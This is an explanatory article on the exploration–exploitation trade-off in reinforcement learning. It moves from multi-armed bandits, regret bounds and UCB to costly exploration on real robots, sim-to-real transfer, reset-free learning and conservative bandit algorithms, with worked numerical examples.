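# Exploration and exploitation when mistakes are costly: from bandit problems to safe and offline reinforcement learning

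## The bandit problem and the price of information

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the conflict, in repeated decisions under uncertainty, between taking the option that looks best on the evidence so far (exploitation) and trying another to learn more (exploration). A doctor choosing between two treatments for the same illness faces this trade-off, as does a news site choosing a headline for each visitor. The trade-off is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the rewards that follow.

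Classical theory assumes that single mistakes are small. A website that chooses a bad headline loses one click, and the next visitor arrives a second later. Much newer work studies problems where this assumption fails. In safe reinforcement learning, the learner must respect limits while it learns. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner is not allowed to experiment at all and has only a record of earlier decisions. Both fields reuse the tools of the classical theory, whose simplest model is the multi-armed bandit.

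### Arms, rewards and regret

In the bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look the same but pay out at different rates. Formally, a learner has K arms and T rounds. In each round it pulls one arm a and receives a random reward with an unknown average μ(a). Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, assumes that the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, that each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The original application was medical trials, where each patient is a round, each treatment is an arm, and the doctor never finds out how a patient would have done on a different treatment. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the problem to William Thompson's work on such trials and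 its modern form to the statistician Herbert Robbins.

The usual yardstick is regret: the reward lost, in total, compared with always taking the best action. If μ* is the mean of the best arm and a₁, a₂, … are the arms the learner pulls, then

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

The formula uses the true means instead of the rewards drawn, so a lucky run of payouts does not lower the regret. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the sum arm by arm. Let Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) be the gap between arm a and the best arm, and N(a) the number of times the learner pulls a. Regret is the sum of Δ(a)·N(a) over all arms, so the learner keeps it low by rarely pulling bad arms.

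In a simple two-armed bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give nothing, so their expected rewards differ by 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always pulls the worse arm has a regret of 1,000, and one that alternates between the two has a regret of 500. Both figures grow in proportion to T. Theorists count such linear regret as failure, because the learner loses as much per round at the end as it did at the start. They aim instead for sublinear regret, where the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

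Alternating does much better when measured by simple regret, which is the reward lost by one final choice, ignoring losses made while learning. After 5,000 pulls of each arm, the chance that the worse one has the higher average is below one in ten billion, so a learner that then commits to the leader is practically certain to be right. It has lost 500 rewards by then. That loss may not matter in a laboratory, where only the final choice may count, but in a clinic every trial is also somebody's treatment. Low regret implies low simple regret, since a learner with regret R(T) can pick one of its past choices at random and lose R(T)/T on average. The converse is false, because alternating leads to low simple regret but high regret.

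### Why a greedy learner can get stuck

A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, without deliberately exploring. Suppose that, in the example, the first pull of the better arm returns 0 and the first pull of the worse arm returns 1. The worse arm's average may later fall, but that first success keeps it above the better arm's average of 0, so the learner never pulls the better arm again. These two first results occur together with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 200, and this lower bound doubles if the number of rounds doubles.

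A greedy learner can correct an overestimate of an arm's value because it keeps pulling that arm, but it can't correct an underestimate that makes it stop pulling the arm. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two arms whose success rates are 0.9 and 0.1. The greedy learner has no regret after the first two pulls with probability 81%, but with probability at least 1% it settles permanently on the worse arm.

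The greedy algorithm can also get trapped on an inferior arm when the learner knows in advance how the arms' means may be related. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, showed that this depends on whether the problem has a decoy. A decoy is an alternative set of means, consistent with the advance knowledge, in which an arm that is actually inferior is the best one but has the same mean as in reality. If the learner keeps pulling that arm, the data fit the decoy as well as they fit the truth, so the learner never has a reason to switch. For finite sets of possibilities, they prove that greedy's regret grows linearly, at least for some initial data, when a decoy exists, and only logarithmically when none does. Two arms whose means add up to a known number have no decoy, because the mean of one determines the mean of the other. But such problems are easy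 for any sensible algorithm. In more typical problems, such as those where an arm's mean is a linear function of its known features, greedy fails on almost every instance.

The probability of getting stuck may be very small, however, and Jedor and colleagues make a good case for the greedy algorithm when there are many arms and few rounds. Several arms are then nearly as good as the best, and the greedy algorithm settles on one of them while a more careful algorithm is still trying the others.

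Robbins's remedy, in 1952, was to force the learner to explore. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes the method for two arms. The learner pulls the apparent leader except in a sparse, prearranged set of rounds, when it pulls the arm it has sampled less. Its average reward then approaches that of the best arm. But a fixed schedule is wasteful because the learner tests a plainly bad arm as often as one that is level with the leader. Slivkins shows that a learner that explores for a set number of rounds and then commits to one arm has regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, while learners that adapt their exploration to the rewards can reach √T. At 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is a regret of 464 compared with 100.

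### Confidence intervals and the UCB rule

To adapt in this way, a learner needs to know how far to trust each average. A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that contains the true average with a stated probability; its ends are the upper and lower confidence bounds. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one for any rewards between 0 and 1. If m is the average of n independent rewards from an arm with true mean μ, then for every r > 0

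P(|m − μ| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−2nr²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for r gives

r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The interval from m − r to m + r contains μ with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and 60 successes in 100 pulls, r is about 0.14 and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74. Halving its width takes four times as many pulls.

A bandit learner uses a confidence interval for every arm in every round, and all of these intervals must hold at once. Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of samples n fixed in advance, but how often the learner has pulled an arm depends on the rewards it received. Slivkins handles this by imagining a tape for each arm with all T of its possible rewards already written on it, so that the nth pull reads the nth cell. The inequality then applies to the first n cells of each tape, for every n, and the sum of the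 failure probabilities bounds the chance that any interval fails. With the radius r = √(2 ln T / n), a single interval fails with probability at most 2/T⁴, and all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T².

The UCB rule (for upper confidence bound) uses these intervals as follows.

1. Pull each arm once.
2. For every arm, take the average reward so far and add the radius √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of pulls of that arm.
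3. Pull the arm with the highest total.
4. Update that arm's average and count, and return to step 2.

Optimism, in the technical sense, means judging an uncertain action by its upper confidence bound, which leads the learner to try it. Pessimism uses the lower confidence bound instead, which leads the learner to avoid the action. A learner that has only a fixed dataset can use the LCB rule, which picks the arm with the highest lower bound.

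Suppose the learner in the example has pulled the better arm 900 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the worse arm 400 times, with an average of 0.5. The upper bounds are 0.74 and 0.71, so it pulls the better arm. Each further pull shrinks that arm's radius, and around its 1,400th pull its upper bound falls to the level of the worse arm's. The learner then pulls the worse arm again. Under this rule, an unlucky start cannot rule out an arm permanently, because the arm's radius stays wide until the learner returns to it.

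The proof bounds how often the learner pulls a suboptimal arm a. While all the intervals hold, the upper bound of the best arm is at least μ*. If the learner pulls a instead, the upper bound of a must be at least as high, and it exceeds μ(a) by at most 2r. Hence Δ(a) ≤ 2√(2 ln T / n), or n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ(a)², and the learner stops pulling the arm once n exceeds this limit. Multiplying the limit by Δ(a) and summing over the suboptimal arms gives a regret of order ln T times the sum of 1/Δ(a).

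In the example, this guarantee allows about 7,400 pulls of the worse arm, for a regret of about 740, which is not much better than the 1,000 from always playing that arm. The guarantee is loose. If both averages equaled their true values, the two upper bounds would balance at about 880 pulls of the worse arm, and the regret would be 88.

Thompson's method, now known as Thompson sampling, reaches a similar result by random draws. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. In each round it draws a mean for each arm from the current distribution and pulls the arm with the highest one. A poorly known arm has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw, while an arm known to be bad almost never does. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved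 that with two arms the method's regret is at most of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³, so it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### The least that exploration can cost

No rule avoids the expense altogether. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found a floor for every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. The condition excludes learners that win by prejudice: one that always pulls the first arm has no regret at all if that arm happens to be the best. For arms that pay 0 or 1, a learner that meets the condition must in the long run pull each inferior arm a, on average, at least about

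ln T / KL(μ(a), μ*)

times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For success rates p and q it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

One can read the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q as the average weight of evidence that one pull gives against a rate of q when the true rate is p. Before dismissing an arm, the learner needs enough evidence to rule out that it is as good as the leading arm. The learner needs more evidence when more rounds remain, because a wrong dismissal would then lose more reward.

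For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.0204, and ln(10,000) is 9.21, so the bound suggests about 450 pulls of the worse arm. Each pull gives up 0.1 rewards on average, for a total of about 45. Always playing the worse arm would give up 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 rewards that a perfectly informed player would expect to collect. The loss of 45 is roughly the price of information in this problem. The bound describes growth as T goes to infinity, so at 10,000 rounds it gives only a rough idea of the loss. Foster and Rakhlin note that KL-UCB, a refinement of the UCB rule, attains the constant in the bound.

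The learner loses more reward when the arms are harder to tell apart. If the better arm had a rate of only 0.55, the same calculation would give about 1,830 pulls and 92 lost rewards. The loss does not keep growing as the gap shrinks, since with a tiny gap even playing the wrong arm throughout loses little, so the worst case is a gap of intermediate size. Telling apart arms that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls of each arm. With K arms and T rounds, when ε is around √(K/T), the learner runs out of rounds before it can identify the better arm, and it loses roughly εT = √(KT). Slivkins proves that for any algorithm there is some problem on which the expected regret is at least of that order. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is 141 and the worst-case gap is near 0.014. The UCB rule comes within a logarithmic factor of this worst-case rate, and a later variant, MOSS, removes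 the factor.

### When actions come in sequences

In a bandit problem, pulling an arm changes only what the learner knows, and the machines stay the same. In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions earn rewards and also change the state in which the learner takes later actions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. In treating a patient, for example, the state might be the patient's present health and the action a choice of drug, which affects the patient's health tomorrow.

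A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The return is the total reward collected, either a plain sum over an episode of H steps or a discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a factor γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. A policy's value at a state is its expected return when starting from that state. For a learner that acts in episodes, regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy it used, added up over the episodes. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

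When actions are taken in sequence, each one also determines what the learner can find out next. Suppose a corridor of rooms has a small reward at the near end, a large one ten steps away, and nothing in between. A learner that has never been to the far end cannot sample it directly, as it could a bandit arm. It has to take ten steps forward in a row without any reward along the way, and if it chose between forward and back by tossing a coin, it would do so about once in a thousand attempts.

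Chen and colleagues describe a natural procedure that estimates the transition probabilities from past data, computes the best policy for the estimate, runs it and repeats. This procedure is greedy, so it can leave a promising region unexplored. The UCB-VI algorithm fixes this with optimism, adding a bonus to actions that the learner has seldom tried. It calculates values backwards from the last step, so a bonus at the far end of the corridor raises the estimated value of every room on the way. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and M episodes, its regret is of order √(SAH³M), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible worst-case rate. The guarantee holds in this form only once M exceeds roughly S³AH³, which is two million episodes for ten states, two actions and ten steps.

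Numbers like that are tolerable only if episodes are easy to run, and even the bandit results assume that mistakes are small and recoverable. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a single pull can lose at most 1 and cannot outweigh thousands of good rounds. The learner can make up for a bad round later, because the same arms remain available with the same means and what it has learned stays useful. In an MDP this needs a further assumption, since an action might lead to a state with no way back; the episodic version restarts after each episode. The bandit results also assume that the learner may try anything. The UCB rule first pulls every arm once, and its bonus then favours the arms about which the learner knows least. This is harmless when the arms are headlines but could be harmful when they are untested drugs. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the burden of exploration falls on the current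 user, while the benefit goes mainly to future ones.

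## Why exploration is cheap in a simulator and costly in deployment

A simulator is a program that computes what would follow from each of the learner's actions, so no user bears the consequences of exploration. A simulated robot can fall down the stairs without breaking anything, and the program can instantly return every object to its starting point. Thousands of copies can run side by side, and simulated time can pass faster than real time.

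Researchers have used this freedom heavily. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that hard problems typically require billions of interactions, citing game-playing programs from 2017 and 2019. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024), Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues used 20 million simulated steps to prepare a robot arm for pushing a puck across a table. The real arm makes eight decisions a second, so 20 million steps would take it four weeks without a pause, and a billion would take four years.

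Training on real robots is far shorter. As, Tirumala and colleagues did more than 100 training runs on three robots for *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026). After about ten minutes of training, an arm could grasp and lift a cube almost every time, but it had started from a policy already trained in simulation. For a four-legged robot, they ran 8,192 simulated copies at once, each with slightly different physics. A policy trained with only 128 copies did about as well in simulation, but on the real robot it was less stable and earned much less reward.

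### What a mistake costs in deployment

On a real robot, even routine practice uses up time, hardware and human attention. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured this with a home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. For every attempt they logged the time, the calls for human help and the total joint travel, a proxy for motor wear. In the first session, six of 11 attempts succeeded, and the failures took up 56% of the time the arm spent on attempts. In five later sessions, the share was 27% under one scheduling rule and 36% under another, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was small, with one arm and one cube, and its policies were fixed. A learner that deliberately tried unfamiliar movements would probably fail more often.

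Human time is often the scarcest resource in real-world training. In the robot experiments of *Q-OIL* (2026), a supervisor watches the arm, takes over when it is about to fail, and rearranges the objects by hand before each episode. Training lasts at most 10,000 steps per task. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls such supervision a bottleneck, because fatigue and expense limit how long a robot can train.

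An online service loses revenue when it explores. The simplest way to explore is to act at random for a fixed share of decisions. If a service makes 10 million decisions a day, a 1% share is 100,000 random decisions. If each earns five cents less on average than the usual choice, the service loses $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. Regret therefore grows linearly with the number of decisions, however much the learner already knows. The average also hides the worst outcomes. If one random action in 10,000 does serious harm, the service causes ten such harms a day. In tasks with many steps, even a small share of random actions disturbs most attempts. At 1% per step, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of including at least one random action.

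A shop faces a similar loss when it decides how much to stock. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that keeps placing the same order and selling out. The store can't learn whether a larger order would also have sold without risking unsold goods. In the paper's model, an operator that keeps exploring without a budget can go bankrupt. The experiments use a simulated fleet of vending machines, so they illustrate how revenue is lost but don't measure a real company's losses.

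In a clinical trial, patients bear the losses from exploration. Suppose two treatments have recovery rates of 60% and 50%. A trial that divides patients equally needs about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On average, 39 fewer patients in the group given the worse treatment recover than if they had received the better one. An adaptive rule can give the worse treatment to fewer patients, but Lai and Robbins's bound implies that it must still give it to some.

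### The gap between simulator and reality

The obvious solution is to make all the mistakes in simulation and deploy only the finished policy. This works when the simulator is accurate enough. Wagenmaker and colleagues restate a classical result, the simulation lemma, which puts a number on "enough". Suppose that, for every state and action, the probabilities that the simulator and reality assign to any set of next states differ by at most ε. If episodes last H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the simulator's best policy falls short of the best real one by at most

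2H²ε.

With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 for ten-step episodes, and at most 20 out of 100 for 100-step episodes. At 500 steps, the bound is no lower than the largest possible loss.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes simulator errors in perception, dynamics and actuation, meaning how motors carry out commands. The cube-grasping arm of As and colleagues found and approached the cube on its first real attempts but often failed to lift it, mainly because the simulator misrepresented the contact between gripper and cube and because real camera images looked different from simulated ones. Their race car parked correctly in simulation but overshot on the real floor. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real arm. All five scored higher in simulation, but their ranking was the same, so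 a simulator can rank policies correctly even when it overstates their performance.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other properties during training so that the policy learns to handle many different environments. This helps if the real environment resembles one of the simulated ones. In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) tested domain randomisation and several more elaborate methods on tasks such as hammering a nail, and all the methods did poorly. The researchers attribute this to physics that the simulator cannot reproduce at any setting.

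Optimisation can make the gap between simulator and reality dangerous, because a learner that searches for the highest simulated reward will also find the simulator's errors. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the shortest simulated path to the goal runs through a state from which the real robot cannot recover.

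Training wholly in simulation therefore doesn't remove the need to explore, because only real actions can reveal where the simulator is wrong. Parikh and colleagues show how an error can stay hidden. They suppose that after the simulator is built, the world changes only in the results of an action that the deployed policy never takes. Updating the simulator with new data from that policy does not help, because the data contain nothing about that action. If the change continues, the total loss grows with the square of the time the system runs. This resembles the greedy learner's trouble with a decoy.

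If nothing has changed and the untried action is worse, every test of it also loses value. Parikh and colleagues propose testing on a random sample of machines, for a period fixed in advance and within a budget for the expected loss. The budget limits the loss if the system hasn't changed, but they calculate it from the simulator, whose accuracy is in doubt.

### Transferring the policies that explore

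Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest a different use for an imperfect simulator. It may be too inaccurate for a robot arm to learn exactly how to push a puck to its target, but accurate enough for the arm to learn how to reach the puck and knock it about. They therefore transfer exploration policies from the simulator, and learn the task from the data those policies collect in the real world.

The corridor from the previous section shows why this can help. Suppose the simulator slightly underestimates the chance that the last door opens, just enough that the small reward at the near end looks better. The optimal policy in simulation then stays near the start, and adding a few random steps will almost never take it to the far end. A policy trained to visit every room walks straight to the last door, where the learner can find out how often it opens.

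Their algorithm has four stages.

1. In the simulator, train a set of policies for each step h that together reach as wide a range of situations as possible.
2. In reality, repeatedly pick one of these policies, follow it up to step h, and then act at random until the episode ends.
3. Estimate the value of each action from the real data, working backwards from the last step, and derive a policy from the estimates.
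4. Try out both this policy and the simulator's optimal policy in reality, and keep the better one.

The theory assumes that simulator and reality share their states, actions, rewards and starting point, and differ only in their transition probabilities, by at most ε. Both must be low-rank MDPs. In such a process, d numbers describe each state and action, another d numbers describe each possible next state, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the transition probability. The learner knows the first list for the simulator but not for reality. Some simulated policy must be able to reach every direction in the space of these numbers, and λ measures how easily it can reach the hardest one. The learner's class of value functions must also be rich enough to represent the result of looking one step ahead from any function in it. With A actions, the guarantee holds if

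ε ≤ λ / (64·d·H·A³).

The learner then finds a policy within any chosen error α of the best after a number of real episodes that grows as d²H¹⁶/α⁸, up to a logarithmic factor. On a problem built like the corridor, transferring the optimal policy and adding random actions takes on the order of 2^H episodes to improve on an error proportional to ε. The theoretical gain is that the number of episodes grows polynomially with the length of the task instead of exponentially.

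The bound is less impressive in actual numbers than in its rate of growth. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on episodes by 256, and H¹⁶ is larger than 2^H until H reaches about 109. The condition on the simulator's accuracy is also severe. With d = 10, ten steps and two actions, λ can be at most 0.1, so ε can be at most two in a million. By the simulation lemma, the simulator's optimal policy would then lose at most 0.0004 out of a possible 10. So the theorem is about removing a small remaining error, and the robot experiments, in which direct transfer failed completely, probably do not meet its conditions.

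Those experiments are the better argument for the method. In one, a simulated arm had to touch a hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick, and a second simulator with different control settings stood in for reality. The transferred optimal policy never touched the ball, so the learner had no reward to learn from. The exploratory policies touched it occasionally, which gave the learner enough reward to succeed. In the test on a real arm, the researchers trained 15 exploratory policies, rewarding them partly for progress on the task and partly for behaving differently from one another. A standard learning algorithm then used their data to improve the policy from simulation. It learned to push the puck to the edge of the table in all six runs, while the same algorithm without the exploratory policies failed in all six. The difference is clear, but it comes from one simple task, and the method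 does nothing to prevent an exploratory policy from causing damage.

Later work has used the simulator to direct real exploration more narrowly. Yin and colleagues keep its value function V, which estimates how promising each state is, and replace the real reward r for moving from state s to s′ with

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The learner gets a bonus for each move towards a state that the simulator rates highly, and it plans only a few steps ahead. It reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour of real training, and 70% at inserting a table leg within two hours. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulator's estimates of reward and value, and uses real data only to correct the simulator's predictions of what each action does. The robots improved with 15 to 30 minutes of data. Both methods depend on the simulator ranking states roughly correctly.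 In the corridor with the misjudged door, its ranking would lead the learner away from the larger reward.

### Learning without resets

All of these robots still return to a starting position between attempts. Reset-free reinforcement learning aims to train robots without these resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes the main approaches. Some methods learn a second policy that undoes the task, and others choose tasks so that each one ends where another can begin. For instance, a robot can practise closing a door if it also learns to open it.

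*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark of six simulated tasks for methods that learn with few resets. The benchmark resets the environment only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, compared with every 100 to 1,000 in ordinary training. It measures both the quality of the policy the learner would deploy, much as simple regret does, and the reward the learner collects during training.

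On the first measure, the results varied widely. The best method without frequent resets closed the door every time, matching a learner with ordinary resets, and beat that learner at moving a mug around a table, 0.98 to 0.80. But it scored only 0.02 at inserting a peg, where the learner with ordinary resets scored a perfect 1.00, and no method made progress in a simulated kitchen. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep a learner near the start and the goal, while one left alone drifts into parts of the world where it has little to learn. The drift has a benefit when learning succeeds. With the mug placed at random, the policy trained with ordinary resets lost 37% of its performance, while two trained without them lost 2% and 14%.

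Large pretrained models have not removed the difficulty. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used simulated pick-and-place tasks to train robot models that take camera images and written instructions. One of them, OpenVLA, reached 65% success with a reset after every task, 37% with a reset after every four tasks, and 0% with a reset after every 32. The objects gradually scattered until some lay out of reach, and from then on every attempt failed. For a second model, resetting the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. Training the robot to tidy up after itself did not help.

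In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) isolated the effect of such traps. As they moved a simulated arm's targets closer to the edge of a table, the share of reset-free attempts that ended with the object irretrievably lost rose from 10% to 95%. When they put a shelf within reach below the edge, objects fell just as often, but the arm could always get them back and no attempt ended in such a loss. Without resets, even a small risk adds up. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of entering a trap, the chance of avoiding one is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000.

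Resets can also require less human labour. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write the robot's reset routines, including one that pulls a graphics card out of its slot and puts it aside for the next attempt. But these routines can only undo changes that the robot is physically able to reverse.

### Four kinds of costly exploration

A bad trial can do four different kinds of harm, sometimes several at once, and each changes the learning problem in its own way.

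Often the only harm from exploration is lost reward, as when a website shows a poor headline. Regret is still a sensible measure in these cases, but the operator may refuse to let performance fall far below the known performance of the baseline policy, the one already in use.

Exploration sometimes breaks a limit, such as a maximum dose or a maximum force on a robot's joint. Extra reward elsewhere does not make an overdose acceptable, so the problem needs a measure of cost separate from reward. The learner must control the constraint violation, which is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the permitted limit.

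If a cube rolls off the table, the agent may lose almost no reward at that moment and break no stated limit, but every later attempt fails. When a mistake cannot be undone, guarantees that rely on returning to the same choices no longer apply.

Exploration may also be forbidden altogether. For example, a hospital may let a learner study its records but not choose treatments. All the data then come from the logging policy, which is how the hospital's doctors chose treatments in the past. How much the learner can find out depends on coverage, which is how well the records represent the states and actions that a new policy would visit. If the doctors never gave a certain drug to patients over 80, the learner cannot try it on them to see what happens.

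## Exploring without falling below a known baseline

Even when exploration risks only lost reward, an operator may be unable to absorb much of that loss at once. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that earns its revenue from clicks on its website. The company wants to try new page designs, but it needs cash every day and can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its present level at any time. An ordinary bandit algorithm would earn the money back eventually, but it loses most at the start, when it has the least data. Testing new designs on a fixed 10% of visitors would respect the limit, but the company would have to decide when to stop, and two designs of similar quality could take too long to tell apart.

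The conservative bandit problem writes the company's limit into the bandit model. One arm, the default, stands for the baseline policy and has mean reward μ₀. The other K arms are the alternatives. If the learner pulls arms a₁, a₂, …, then at every round t it must satisfy

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t.

The number α is the share of the default's reward that the learner may give up, 0.1 in the company's case. Like regret, the constraint uses true mean rewards rather than the rewards drawn.

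### The exploration budget

The budget is the left side of the constraint minus the right side, so the constraint holds as long as the budget is never negative. Each play of the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, while each play of an arm whose mean is below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

In the problem that Wu and colleagues simulate, the default has a mean of 0.5, one alternative has 0.6 and three have 0.4. With α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45 per round. A default play adds 0.05 to the budget, a pull of the best arm adds 0.15, and a pull of a bad arm subtracts 0.05. A learner that knew these means could offset each bad pull with one default play. But an untried arm might have a mean of zero, so the learner needs a budget of 0.45 to try one. It must therefore play the default nine times before the first trial. This number equals (1 − α)/α, so it depends only on α, and with α = 0.01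 it rises to 99.

### Conservative UCB

The algorithm Conservative UCB adds a budget check to the UCB rule. In each round it does the following.

1. Compute upper and lower confidence bounds for every arm, with no lower bound below zero. If the default's mean is known, both of its bounds equal μ₀.
2. Find the arm with the highest upper bound.
3. Add up the current lower bounds of all the arms pulled so far, counting each arm once per pull. Add the lower bound of the proposed arm and subtract (1 − α)μ₀t. The result is a lower bound on the budget after the proposed pull.
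4. If the result is zero or more, pull the proposed arm. Otherwise, play the default.

The learner thus uses optimistic estimates to choose an action and pessimistic ones to check that trying it would not break the constraint. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals hold, so the true budget is at least as large as the calculated one and the constraint is met in every round.

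The confidence radius is roughly √(L/n) after n pulls, where L is a logarithmic term. In the example, L is about 18 for 10,000 rounds and an error probability of one in 10,000. The learner plays the default nine times and tries an alternative in the tenth round. After one pull the confidence radius is still wide, so that arm's lower bound stays at zero and the learner must play the default nine more times before the next trial. The learner keeps exploring in one round out of ten until some arm's lower bound rises above zero. This takes about 50 pulls of the best arm if its observed average matches its true mean.

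After that, each trial, including past ones, needs fewer default plays to cover it, because step 3 values every earlier pull at the latest lower bound. After 200 pulls, the best arm's lower bound is about 0.3, which is 0.15 per pull below the required 0.45. The total shortfall is then 30, its maximum, and takes 600 default plays to cover. With more pulls, the bound rises fast enough to reduce the total shortfall, which reaches zero after 800 pulls, when the bound reaches 0.45. From then on, pulling the best arm adds to the calculated budget and allows trials of other arms.

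### The price of the guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Conservative UCB over T rounds is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The first term is the usual worst-case regret of UCB, and the second is the extra regret caused by the constraint. The proof uses the last round in which the learner played the default. The calculated budget was too small in that round, so the earlier default plays, which added αμ₀ each, had added less in total than the alternatives had used up. Bad alternatives use up a limited amount because UCB soon stops pulling them, and good ones do because their rewards eventually make up for what they used. Both amounts grow only with L, so the number of default plays does too.

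A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays the default until the budget covers the worst regret that UCB could incur in all the remaining rounds, and then runs UCB without any checks. This can multiply the regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the usual regret term is 2,000. Conservative UCB adds 80 to it, while BudgetFirst plays the default 40,000 times before it tries anything else.

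But saving up first can work better than this comparison suggests. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that BudgetFirst saves far more than it needs. UCB's regret grows only like √T, while the constraint permits a shortfall from the best arm that grows in proportion to T (by 0.15 per round in the example). The permitted shortfall therefore eventually overtakes the regret, and the learner needs to save only enough to cover the largest amount by which regret exceeds it before then. In the example, again ignoring constants and logarithms, about 670 default plays are enough, however long the learner goes on. A learner that saves this amount has the best possible worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. However, it must know in advance how much better the best arm is than the default, which is much of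 what it set out to learn. A second algorithm by Yang and colleagues achieves the same order of regret without this knowledge by checking lower bounds as it goes, much as Conservative UCB does.

No algorithm can avoid the added regret on every problem. Wu and colleagues proved that, if α and μ₀ are not too extreme, any algorithm that always meets the constraint has on some problem an expected regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) or √(KT), whichever is larger. Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The lower bound holds even for a learner that has to meet the constraint only in the last round, so requiring it in every round raises the worst-case regret by at most that logarithmic factor. The sharper lower bound of Yang and colleagues also depends on how close the default is to the best arm. As the default approaches the best arm, the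 added regret falls to zero, because playing the default then loses almost nothing.

These results describe rates of growth, and the constants are large. At 10,000 rounds, the detailed bound for the example is about 6,500, although a learner that never explored would lose only 1,000. The simulations are more informative. Wu and colleagues averaged about 4,000 runs for each setting and found that, with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually performed nearly as well as UCB. Its regret rose as α approached zero. Whether the default's mean was known or had to be estimated made little difference. A rival algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds, because it is designed to meet the constraint only at the end.

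### Reducing unnecessary caution

Conservative UCB deducts 0.45 from its budget for the first pull of a bad arm that actually uses only 0.05. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, measured the effect of this overestimate by simulating a version that knew the true budget. That version had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while Conservative UCB had much higher regret. Most of the extra regret in practice therefore comes from uncertainty about the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

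They made two changes. Instead of adding up a lower bound for every past pull, their algorithm takes the total reward actually received and subtracts a single margin for luck. This margin is smaller than the separate margins combined because good and bad luck partly cancel out across arms. And if the UCB arm is too risky to pull, the algorithm picks the arm with the highest upper bound among those that are safe enough, and uses the default only if there are none. In tests on 70 random problems with ten arms, a million rounds and α = 0.05, the new algorithm cut regret by more than 51% even on the problem where its advantage was smallest. The first change alone cut it by 43% and the second by 12%.

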